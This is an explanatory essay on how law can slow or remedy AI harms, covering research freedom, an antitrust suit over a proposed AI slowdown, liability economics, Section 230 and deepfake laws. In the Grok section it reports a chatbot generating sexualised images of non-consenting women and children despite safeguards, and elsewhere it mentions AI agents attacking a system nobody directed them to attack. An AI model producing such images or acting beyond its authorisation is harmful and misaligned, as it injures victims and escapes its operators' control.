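*The Progressive* also shows how quickly such an order can become useless, since a court cannot make a file secret again once it is public. Weights are easier to protect than a bomb design in one respect, because nobody can reconstruct billions of numbers from library research the way Morland reconstructed his design. But a rival could still train an equally capable model without them.

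Training a model is further from speech than publishing one. A limit on computing restricts the use of machines and electricity, whatever ideas the model will later express, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to perform experiments. A developer could answer that models produce text, and that the Court has protected the means of producing speech before. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that singled out the press. But a training limit that applied equally to models for chemistry, coding and conversation would look much more like ordinary industrial regulation.

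### Scientific freedom in Europe

Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint" and academic freedom shall be respected. Courts can enforce this article, and in 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on it in ruling against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest.

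However, Article 52 of the Charter allows the EU and its members to restrict this right by law if the restriction is proportionate, serves a genuine public interest and leaves the essence of the right intact. Requiring a licence for dangerous experiments could meet those conditions, but a ban on all AI research would be much harder to justify.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also exempts scientific research. The Act doesn't apply to models or systems that people develop and put into service solely for that purpose. It also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. So a university can try a risky new training method without meeting the duties a company would have when selling the result.

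The EU AI Act's research exemptions are limited. The pre-market exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, and the exemption for models made solely for science doesn't cover a model that a company sells. Other EU laws still apply to research. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will reach the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", normally 10²⁵ training operations, so notice can be due before the model is finished.

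The law is less clear about a company that trains a very powerful model, never sells it, and uses it only to build the next one. The company could argue that the law doesn't apply because the model has never reached the market. The Commission could point to the Act's preamble, which states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but can't override its articles. This uncertainty matters a great deal if companies keep their most dangerous models to themselves.

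### When rivals agree to slow down

Anthropic can delay its own model for six weeks without an antitrust problem, because a company may generally set its own pace. The risk arises if it agrees with competitors to delay. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

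Safety is a weaker legal defense than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on its members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem and held that such arguments should be made to Congress.

Companies have also abused agreements about technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A judge might reasonably consider these cases when reviewing a pact to slow AI.

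Amodei expected this kind of trouble. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei used his September essay to ask the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies heavily on the companies' public statements. The complaint quotes Musk's reply to the essay, "Dario is right", and Amodei's promise that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To an antitrust lawyer, that promise sounds like a motive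 for forming a cartel, though Amodei meant it to reassure his competitors.

The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met privately and regularly since July, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). They say subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so customers overpay if the improvements slow down while the price stays the same. They want the court to end the alleged agreement and award damages, which courts triple in antitrust cases. As an invented example, if 10 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month, the loss after a year would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

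The case has obvious weaknesses. Praising an essay is not a promise to train models more slowly, and Altman committed OpenAI only to outside evaluators. The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has appeared yet. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all", but thinks private agreements between powerful companies would make this more likely.

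As of early October, the companies had not responded to the complaint and the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers. The responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23. Meta is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had resisted the idea of a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

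### Exemption or guidance?

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has found little support in Washington. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Critics of big business also opposed the request, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

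Congress had shown more interest earlier in the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also backed a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Lawfare suggests using the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks as a model, but sharing that information is very different from agreeing with a rival on when to train the next model.

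Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can easily withdraw its guidance. At least one respondent would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the panel and gave no count of the answers, so they may not represent the views of the field.

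The Justice Department and the FTC are rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies are already freer to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

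That is probably true of shared tests and incident reports. But guidance has a serious gap if companies agree to limit progress itself, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing. The subscribers in *Buist* could have brought the same case despite such a letter. The experts are right to worry about a broad exemption, but only legislation can reliably protect companies from private lawsuits. The existing Defense Production Act might help, but only if officials wanted a slowdown. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

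### Which tools are legally easiest?

An American government that wanted to slow dangerous research could use several tools. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to defend in court.

| Tool | What makes it possible | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | The government can choose what research to pay for | It can't use a grant to control what researchers say outside the project |
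| Safety rules for laboratories | Congress can regulate dangerous activities, whoever pays for them | New duties for AI companies would generally need a new statute |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can already restrict chips and unpublished technology | Controls on published code or weights invite another *Bernstein* |
| Outright bans on an activity | Congress can make dangerous acts a crime | A ban needs a clear statute, and becomes vulnerable if it extends to ideas |
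| Limits on publication | The Atomic Energy Act, for nuclear weapons | The presumption against prior restraint |

A ban on research is easier to defend than a limit on publishing it. Congress has banned some work. Since 2004, anyone who makes or possesses smallpox virus without the health department's authority has faced at least 25 years in prison. The law restricts what people do with the virus but leaves them free to write about it. A ban on training runs above a certain size could work the same way, though a ban on discussing better algorithms could not.

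A ban on research is much harder to pass than to defend in court. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic importance, so a president could not easily ban training frontier AI models by reinterpreting an old law. The government can attach conditions to research funding without a new vote in Congress, as it does in biology, but those conditions don't cover privately funded work. Safety rules can. Laboratories that keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register, submit to security checks and admit inspectors even if they take no federal money.

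A compulsory waiting period for new AI models would be a safety rule of this kind. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the same law would not need to agree with one another to slow down.

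## How can law prevent harm once a technology exists?

A limit on training can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Governments can still make rules about its use, and courts can make people pay for the harm they cause. People usually mean this when they call law the last line of defence, but the phrase can describe two things.

### A barrier or a backstop

A law can act as a barrier that stops harm before it happens. If an inspector finds a torn air filter in a virus laboratory and closes the building before the virus escapes, nobody gets infected. Licences, mandatory tests and bans can work this way if somebody enforces them in time.

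A legal backstop, such as criminal punishment or liability for damages, deters people from causing harm and compensates victims afterwards. The prospect of prison and a large bill keeps many people from driving drunk, even though nothing physically stops them. The deterrent is weaker for drivers who expect to get away with it or have no money to lose. Compensation is also much less adequate when a child is killed than when a car is dented.

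Lawsuits are mostly a backstop. A court can also order someone to stop, but usually only after the first victims have come forward.

### How liability deters

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. The economist Steven Shavell summarises the standard theory in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). A company spends x on precautions, and the more it spends, the lower the chance p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society does best when the total, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible.

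Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot company could cause $100 million in harm and has three options each year.

| Spending on safety | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 3% | $3 million | $5 million |
| $6 million | 1% | $1 million | $7 million |

Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes. Because it bears the cost of both precautions and harm, it spends $2 million on precautions. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court sets that standard at $2 million, the company again spends $2 million, because it would expect to pay $10 million in damages if it spent nothing.

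Courts apply negligence to most accidents and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. But negligence has drawbacks for a new technology. A court has to decide how much care was reasonable, which is hard when the industry has no settled safety practices. A careful company also pays nothing for the harm it still causes, here $3 million a year, so it may launch more products than it should. Shavell points out that the same problem affects any behavior courts find hard to judge, including research and development.

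### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984, Shavell asked when society should rely on liability and when on advance rules. The answer depends on four questions:

1. **Who knows more about the risk?** If companies know more than officials, liability lets them choose the best precautions. If officials know more, they can simply require the right ones.
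2. **Can the injurer pay?** A company that can't pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it. An advance rule doesn't depend on the company's wealth.
3. **Will the injurer be sued?** Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.
4. **What does each system cost to run?** Courts have work to do only when somebody gets hurt, while inspectors also have to check companies that never hurt anyone.

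Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for typical accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment call for rules set in advance. Liability works poorly for pollution, for example, because a factory may harm thousands of people slightly, the illnesses may appear decades later, and by then it may be impossible to tell which patients the factory made ill.

Liability's cost advantage is smaller than it looks because lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the time of those involved cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

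### A $10 billion risk and a $1 billion firm

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a firm's AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so society should be willing to pay up to that much each year to remove the risk.

If the firm is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million. If courts would hold it liable in only one case in five, its expected loss falls to $200,000. A safety measure that costs $5 million a year would be a bargain for society, but a firm that considered only its own money wouldn't buy it.

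Real firms have other reasons to be careful. Most managers don't want to hurt anyone, and an accident can drive customers away long before a court rules. But even if these reasons made the risk ten times as important to a firm, the firm would still value safety at a fifth of its worth to society.

The table shows how much the firm would pay each year to remove the risk under different legal arrangements, assuming that an insurer can see how risky the firm is and charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

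| Arrangement | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|
| The firm can pay in full and courts always hold it liable | $10 million |
| The firm is worth $1 billion and courts always hold it liable | $1 million |
| The firm is worth $1 billion and courts hold it liable one time in five | $200,000 |
| The same, with damages five times the harm | $200,000 |
| The same, with ordinary damages and compulsory insurance for $10 billion | $2 million |
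| The same, with fivefold damages and compulsory insurance for $50 billion | $10 million |

### Higher damages, insurance and advance rules

Higher damages can make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability. Shavell shows that if courts hold a firm liable for a harm h with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. For a harm of $100 million and a one-in-five chance of liability, the right award is $500 million, which this firm could pay. For a harm of $10 billion, the award would have to be $50 billion, but the firm can't lose more than $1 billion. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so courts probably couldn't make up for a firm that escapes liability 98% of the time. If judges sometimes mistakenly blame careful firms, very high damages can also make firms too cautious.

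Compulsory insurance makes money available for compensation and gives the insurer a reason to monitor the firm. The insurer can inspect the firm, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover, and a firm that removes the risk pays a lower premium. Few firms would buy enough insurance voluntarily, because a firm worth $1 billion that insures against a $10 billion loss is mostly paying to protect other people.

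The usual objection to insurance is that people take less care when someone else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. If an insurer can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, insurance can make accidents more likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurers that improved safety and of insurers that failed to, some because they charged too little in order to win customers. Trout thinks insurance could reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, but only if governments required it. He would have the requirement cover catastrophic harm, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, and favour one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers. He would also forbid developers to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, since the risk would then never leave the company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company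 did not fund the research.

Insurers may also refuse to sell. In the 1980s, American vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers struggled to afford liability insurance, and some could not get it at all. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, blames the immense uncertainty of the liability system at the time. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers already sell policies made for AI, but these cover everyday losses, and insurers may still refuse to sell $10 billion of cover to one developer.

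An advance rule could require the $5 million safety measure regardless of what the firm is worth or who might sue, but it is hard to know what to require. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules for frontier AI can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe, last longer but are harder to enforce. They recommend starting with principles under close supervision, then adding specific rules as officials learn more.

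Another option is a tax equal to the expected harm. This firm could easily pay $10 million a year, though it could never pay $10 billion at once. But officials would have to know whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new AI model that precisely.

Each approach has different weaknesses, so there is a good case for combining them. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that using both is generally best. A rule can set a minimum that even a firm unable to pay damages must meet, while liability gives richer firms a reason to do more. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, would let compliance with safety standards reduce or sometimes end a firm's liability, because unpredictable courts discourage useful work. That seems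 reasonable for a mature industry, but in AI it could protect a company that met last year's standard while ignoring a danger it had discovered since.

### How generative AI does on the tests

AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is an argument for liability. But the developers of a base model may not know how others will fine-tune it or why, as Wang and Barocas (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*.

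Defendants vary widely in their ability to pay damages. A large AI company can compensate someone its chatbot defames, but it may not be able to compensate the victims of an epidemic. Many smaller firms build products on other companies' models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because they are often provided by young companies with little money to pay damages. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may have no money at all.

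The chance of a successful lawsuit is often small. Suppose the victim of an anonymous deepfake has a 50% chance of identifying its maker, a 50% chance that the maker lives where a court can enforce its judgment, and a 50% chance of then proving the case. The overall chance is 12.5%, so damages would have to be eight times the harm to deter properly. A judgment against someone abroad may be worthless if they have no property in the victim's country and the courts in their own country won't enforce it.

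Suing a company avoids the problem of anonymity, but it may be unclear which company to sue. One firm may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it, and a third built the app, while a user typed the request. Each can blame the others. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists these long chains of parties, and the difficulty of seeing why a model behaved as it did, among the main reasons existing liability law fits AI badly.

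Causation may be the hardest problem. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company in this position can also argue that the attacker would have acted anyway.

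Statistics showing that a product causes harm don't necessarily help its victims win in court. If a chatbot raises the number of some kind of injury from 100 a year to 120, any one victim has only a 17% chance of being among the extra 20. Civil courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If every victim sued on the statistics alone, all 120 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 20 injuries it caused.

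Open-weight models weaken even the court's power to prevent a repetition, since no order can reach every copy.

Liability works best when a large company runs a closed model and harms someone it can identify and afford to compensate. It works badly against anonymous users and for disasters that cause more damage than any company could pay for. Rules set in advance aren't automatically better, because someone who ignores the threat of a lawsuit will probably ignore a licence requirement too. A rule therefore has to apply to someone officials can find, such as a developer or a hosting site.

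### When is AI a defective product?

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. The defect may be a mistake in manufacturing, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability Gathering Storm* gives the traditional example of a Coke bottle that explodes when a customer opens it. The customer could recover damages unless someone else had shaken the bottle first.

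American courts have become more willing to hold manufacturers responsible for misuse they could foresee. That could help people harmed by image models, since Stable Diffusion's inventors predicted deepfakes. But courts are still reluctant to blame a manufacturer for another person's deliberate crime, and they disagree about whether software counts as a product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. However, the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it doesn't help someone whose only loss is to their reputation. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside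 any business. A separate directive on AI liability would have made fault easier to prove, but the EU never adopted it.

Customers have protection besides liability, because they can stop buying a product they know is dangerous. A woman shown in a deepfake never bought the image model, so its maker loses no sale when she objects. Liability therefore matters more for people who aren't customers, and they are also the least able to find out what went wrong.

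### Section 230

In the United States, a company may have a defence that ends the case before the court considers defects. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online platform as the "publisher or speaker" of content that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection doesn't cover a company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains. It also doesn't block federal criminal charges.

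An AI company can argue that its chatbot only remixes other people's writing at a user's request. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this defense should fail when the false claim appeared nowhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people, too, build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, yet are not exempt from libel law. This reply is the stronger argument when the chatbot invents an accusation, but it is weaker when the chatbot copies or lightly edits a user's own words.

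In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money in a stock fraud after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads. They alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that early stage, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports. But he did apply it to the original complaint in a related case against Meta, according to The Next Web (2026). Plaintiffs can also lose when Section 230 doesn't apply, as the *Bouck* investors did, according to a June post on Eric Goldman's law blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

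*Bouck* is one trial judge's view and doesn't bind other courts. Swift (January 2026) considered it still undecided whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts it (*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*).

Many plaintiffs suing over chatbots try to bring claims that don't depend on treating the company as a publisher. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), courts have let such claims go ahead when the plaintiffs blamed the system's design, its missing safeguards or the company's lack of care.

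Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company can't immediately appeal a judge's decision to deny it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long, costly lawsuits before they can win. Large companies can afford that, but small ones may settle weak claims or remove lawful posts to avoid being sued.

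### Does law always lag behind technology?

People often say that technology moves too fast for the law. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western policy, with exceptions such as nuclear power and human cloning.

Two EU laws illustrate the lag. The EU passed a directive on electronic money in 2000, but new services such as PayPal soon made it obsolete, and the EU replaced it only in 2009 (Pagallo, 2025, *LLMs meet the AI Act*). The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could finish the law.

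These examples concern laws written for a particular technology, but general laws apply to a new technology from the first day. Cheating someone with a cloned voice is fraud, just as it is with a forged letter, and an employer who illegally rejects applicants because of their race can't escape liability by blaming the software. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's privacy regulator ordered a ban on it under data protection rules that predated it. OpenAI made changes and restored the service a month later.

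Old laws can also fit new situations poorly. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person is doing the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person. The law punishes intentional access, so it may be hard to apply when agents attack a system that nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's did.

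Even when an old law clearly applies, people may wait years to learn what it requires. AI companies already have a duty to take reasonable care, but they learn little from it until courts have decided some cases. Ball notes that most injury lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a precedent. Rules may therefore exist before a new technology does, but their interpretation and enforcement often lag, which is little help to the victim of a harm that spreads in an afternoon.

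### Rules for the model or for its uses?

Legislators can regulate a model itself or what people do with it. Wang and Barocas favour rules about uses, because the same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and check computer code, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. A rule covering all of them has to rely on technical features such as model size or compute, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of particular harms. Wang and Barocas call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Stable Diffusion, for example, took far less computing to train than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, yet people have used it to make abuse images.

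Rules set in advance about the data used to build a model can also require something impossible. An early draft of the AI Act required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues object that this conflicts with basic statistics, since nobody can check a dataset for errors without already knowing the truth. They would rather make companies liable for harm and leave them to work out how to fix their data. The final text requires error-free and complete data only to "the best extent possible".

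A rule about uses doesn't restrict harmless work or need rewriting for every new model. But it is hard to enforce, because officials would have to find the one dangerous user among millions, and by then the harm may have happened. A rule for the few developers of frontier models is much easier to check. The AI Act now combines both approaches. Its duties increase with the risk of a use, and it sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

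That mixture is sensible because the harms differ. For defamation or biased hiring, a rule about use is usually enough, since a court can correct the record or compensate the applicant. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, officials can't wait for the first misuse. They could require tests before release, but Wang and Barocas also recommend looking for controls elsewhere in the chain of events that leads to harm. Someone with instructions for building a virus may still need to order DNA, and a company that screens its orders can refuse to supply it, whichever model wrote the instructions.

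## Has law curbed sexual and political deepfakes?

Sexual deepfakes are probably the fairest test of whether law can limit harm now that image models have spread, because the victims are real people, almost nobody defends the practice, and several governments have passed laws against it since 2024. Police have made arrests and some large websites have closed, but nobody has shown that the number of victims has fallen. Laws against political deepfakes have done worse in the United States, where a judge blocked most of California's main law on them about two weeks after it took effect.

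### How many people are affected

The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Video models improved greatly over that year, which probably explains much of the increase. The charity can count only videos that its analysts find or that members of the public report, so the true number is certainly higher.

Surveys reach victims who never contacted a charity or the police. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, published in 2024, 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, found a rate of about 6% among 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims within a year. These figures leave out people who don't know that deepfakes of them exist.

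Much of the supply of sexual deepfakes comes from "nudify" sites, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The ten most popular drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Traffic is only a rough guide to the number of images made, because some visitors make many and others make none.

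Women in politics are frequent targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. But only eight members, all women, had a sexual fake of themselves online at the time, about 3% of the women in the parliament. Another 22 members appeared on pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool. Many of the other hits were search results for pages that no longer existed.

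### What each law forbids

| Place | What individuals may not do | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent, or threaten to (Take It Down Act, 2025) | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 |
| Britain | Share one (since January 2024), or make or request one of an adult (since February 2026) | Platforms must reduce the risk of illegal images and remove them |
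| South Korea | Make or share one; since 2024, also buy, keep or watch one | Platforms must remove illegal sexual images that people report |
| European Union | National laws vary, but every member except Denmark must make sharing one a crime by June 2027 | Nobody may offer an AI system that makes them, since December 2, 2026 |

The American law punishes publication with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. It doesn't punish an adult who makes a fake nude of another adult and keeps it private.

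Under the Take It Down Act, the victim has to find the picture and send a removal request to each platform that carries it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it, and must also look for identical copies, but only on its own service. In that time, one copy would become 256 if the number doubled every six hours. If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

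In May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The FTC doesn't seem to have published how many images platforms have removed since then, or how often they miss the 48-hour deadline. Britain has adopted the same limit, but Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU has no fixed deadline.

South Korea has the strictest criminal law of the four and unusually clear police figures. Police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. In August 2024, journalists exposed Telegram groups in which people traded fakes of students and teachers, and within weeks parliament raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes to seven years. People who view them can now be sentenced to up to three years.

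Police arrested 682 people for these crimes in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers. So the authorities can find offenders when they try. But we can't tell from the figures whether the tougher law deters anyone, because more victims also come forward after a scandal. Long sentences may also do little to deter a 15-year-old who thinks of the fake as a prank.

### Grok

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to alter pictures that other people had posted, using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began asking Grok to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied images from the week after Christmas and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", as Computer Weekly reported. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women.

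Two larger estimates cover the weeks around New Year. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at about 3 million in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 as a minimum and describes all of the images as child sexual abuse material. The evidence doesn't establish either claim. The researchers checked a sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million, found 101 sexualised images of children and scaled that up to the full set. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be 20% higher or lower, and not every such image would be illegal. Even the low end is more than 18,000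 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

X first blamed its users, warning through its safety account in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). On January 9 the company limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app. About five days later it said it had stopped Grok on X from putting real people in revealing clothes. It also said it would block such requests in countries where the images were illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

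These changes didn't fully work. Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January with photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a second round later that month.

Governments reacted quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, then restored access a few weeks later after X promised new safeguards. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. The European Commission followed on January 26 and Ireland's privacy regulator on February 17, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices. Spain's government ordered an investigation of X, Meta and TikTok.

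The investigations have been much slower. In October Ofcom reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission's investigation was still open on December 3. None of these regulators is known to have fined X or xAI over the images. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that was for misleading users with its blue checkmarks. The US Justice Department has since backed X's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), so a penalty over Grok could also lead to a dispute with Washington.

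British law also had gaps. Parliament made it a crime in 2025 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, but ministers had not brought the offence into force when the scandal began. Ofcom also said that the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot, so pictures made in the separate Grok app were largely not covered.

The EU had a better tool, the Digital Services Act, but didn't use it in time. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A rule meant to prevent harm can't prevent much if the company decides which of its products the rule covers and nobody objects until after the scandal.

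Individual users have faced quicker consequences than the company. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn. Victims are suing xAI over Grok's images, and in July xAI sued one of its users over them.

Public pressure and the threat of being blocked seem to have changed Grok faster than any legal penalty. They could work because xAI can alter Grok, a closed model, for every user at once, and because Musk's companies, unlike most nudify sites, have names, offices and customers to lose.

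### Closing the sites

In May 2025, a week after Congress passed the Take It Down Act, the largest site for sexual deepfake videos shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently dropped it. Nobody has shown that the provider acted because of the new law, but the timing suggests it may have, and the site's operators had ignored public condemnation for years.

Prosecutors have closed some sexual deepfake sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 nudify sites in 2024, and ten were offline or unavailable in California by June 2025. In June 2026 authorities seized CFAKE, a large collection of fake celebrity nudes, and New York prosecutors have seized other sites since. More than three months after the CFAKE seizure, Shultz and colleagues searched Google for the names of ten members of the European Parliament and still got results for the site. The pictures no longer loaded,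 but the results still connected those politicians' names with pornography. The researchers recommend that search engines remove every result for a site once authorities seize it.

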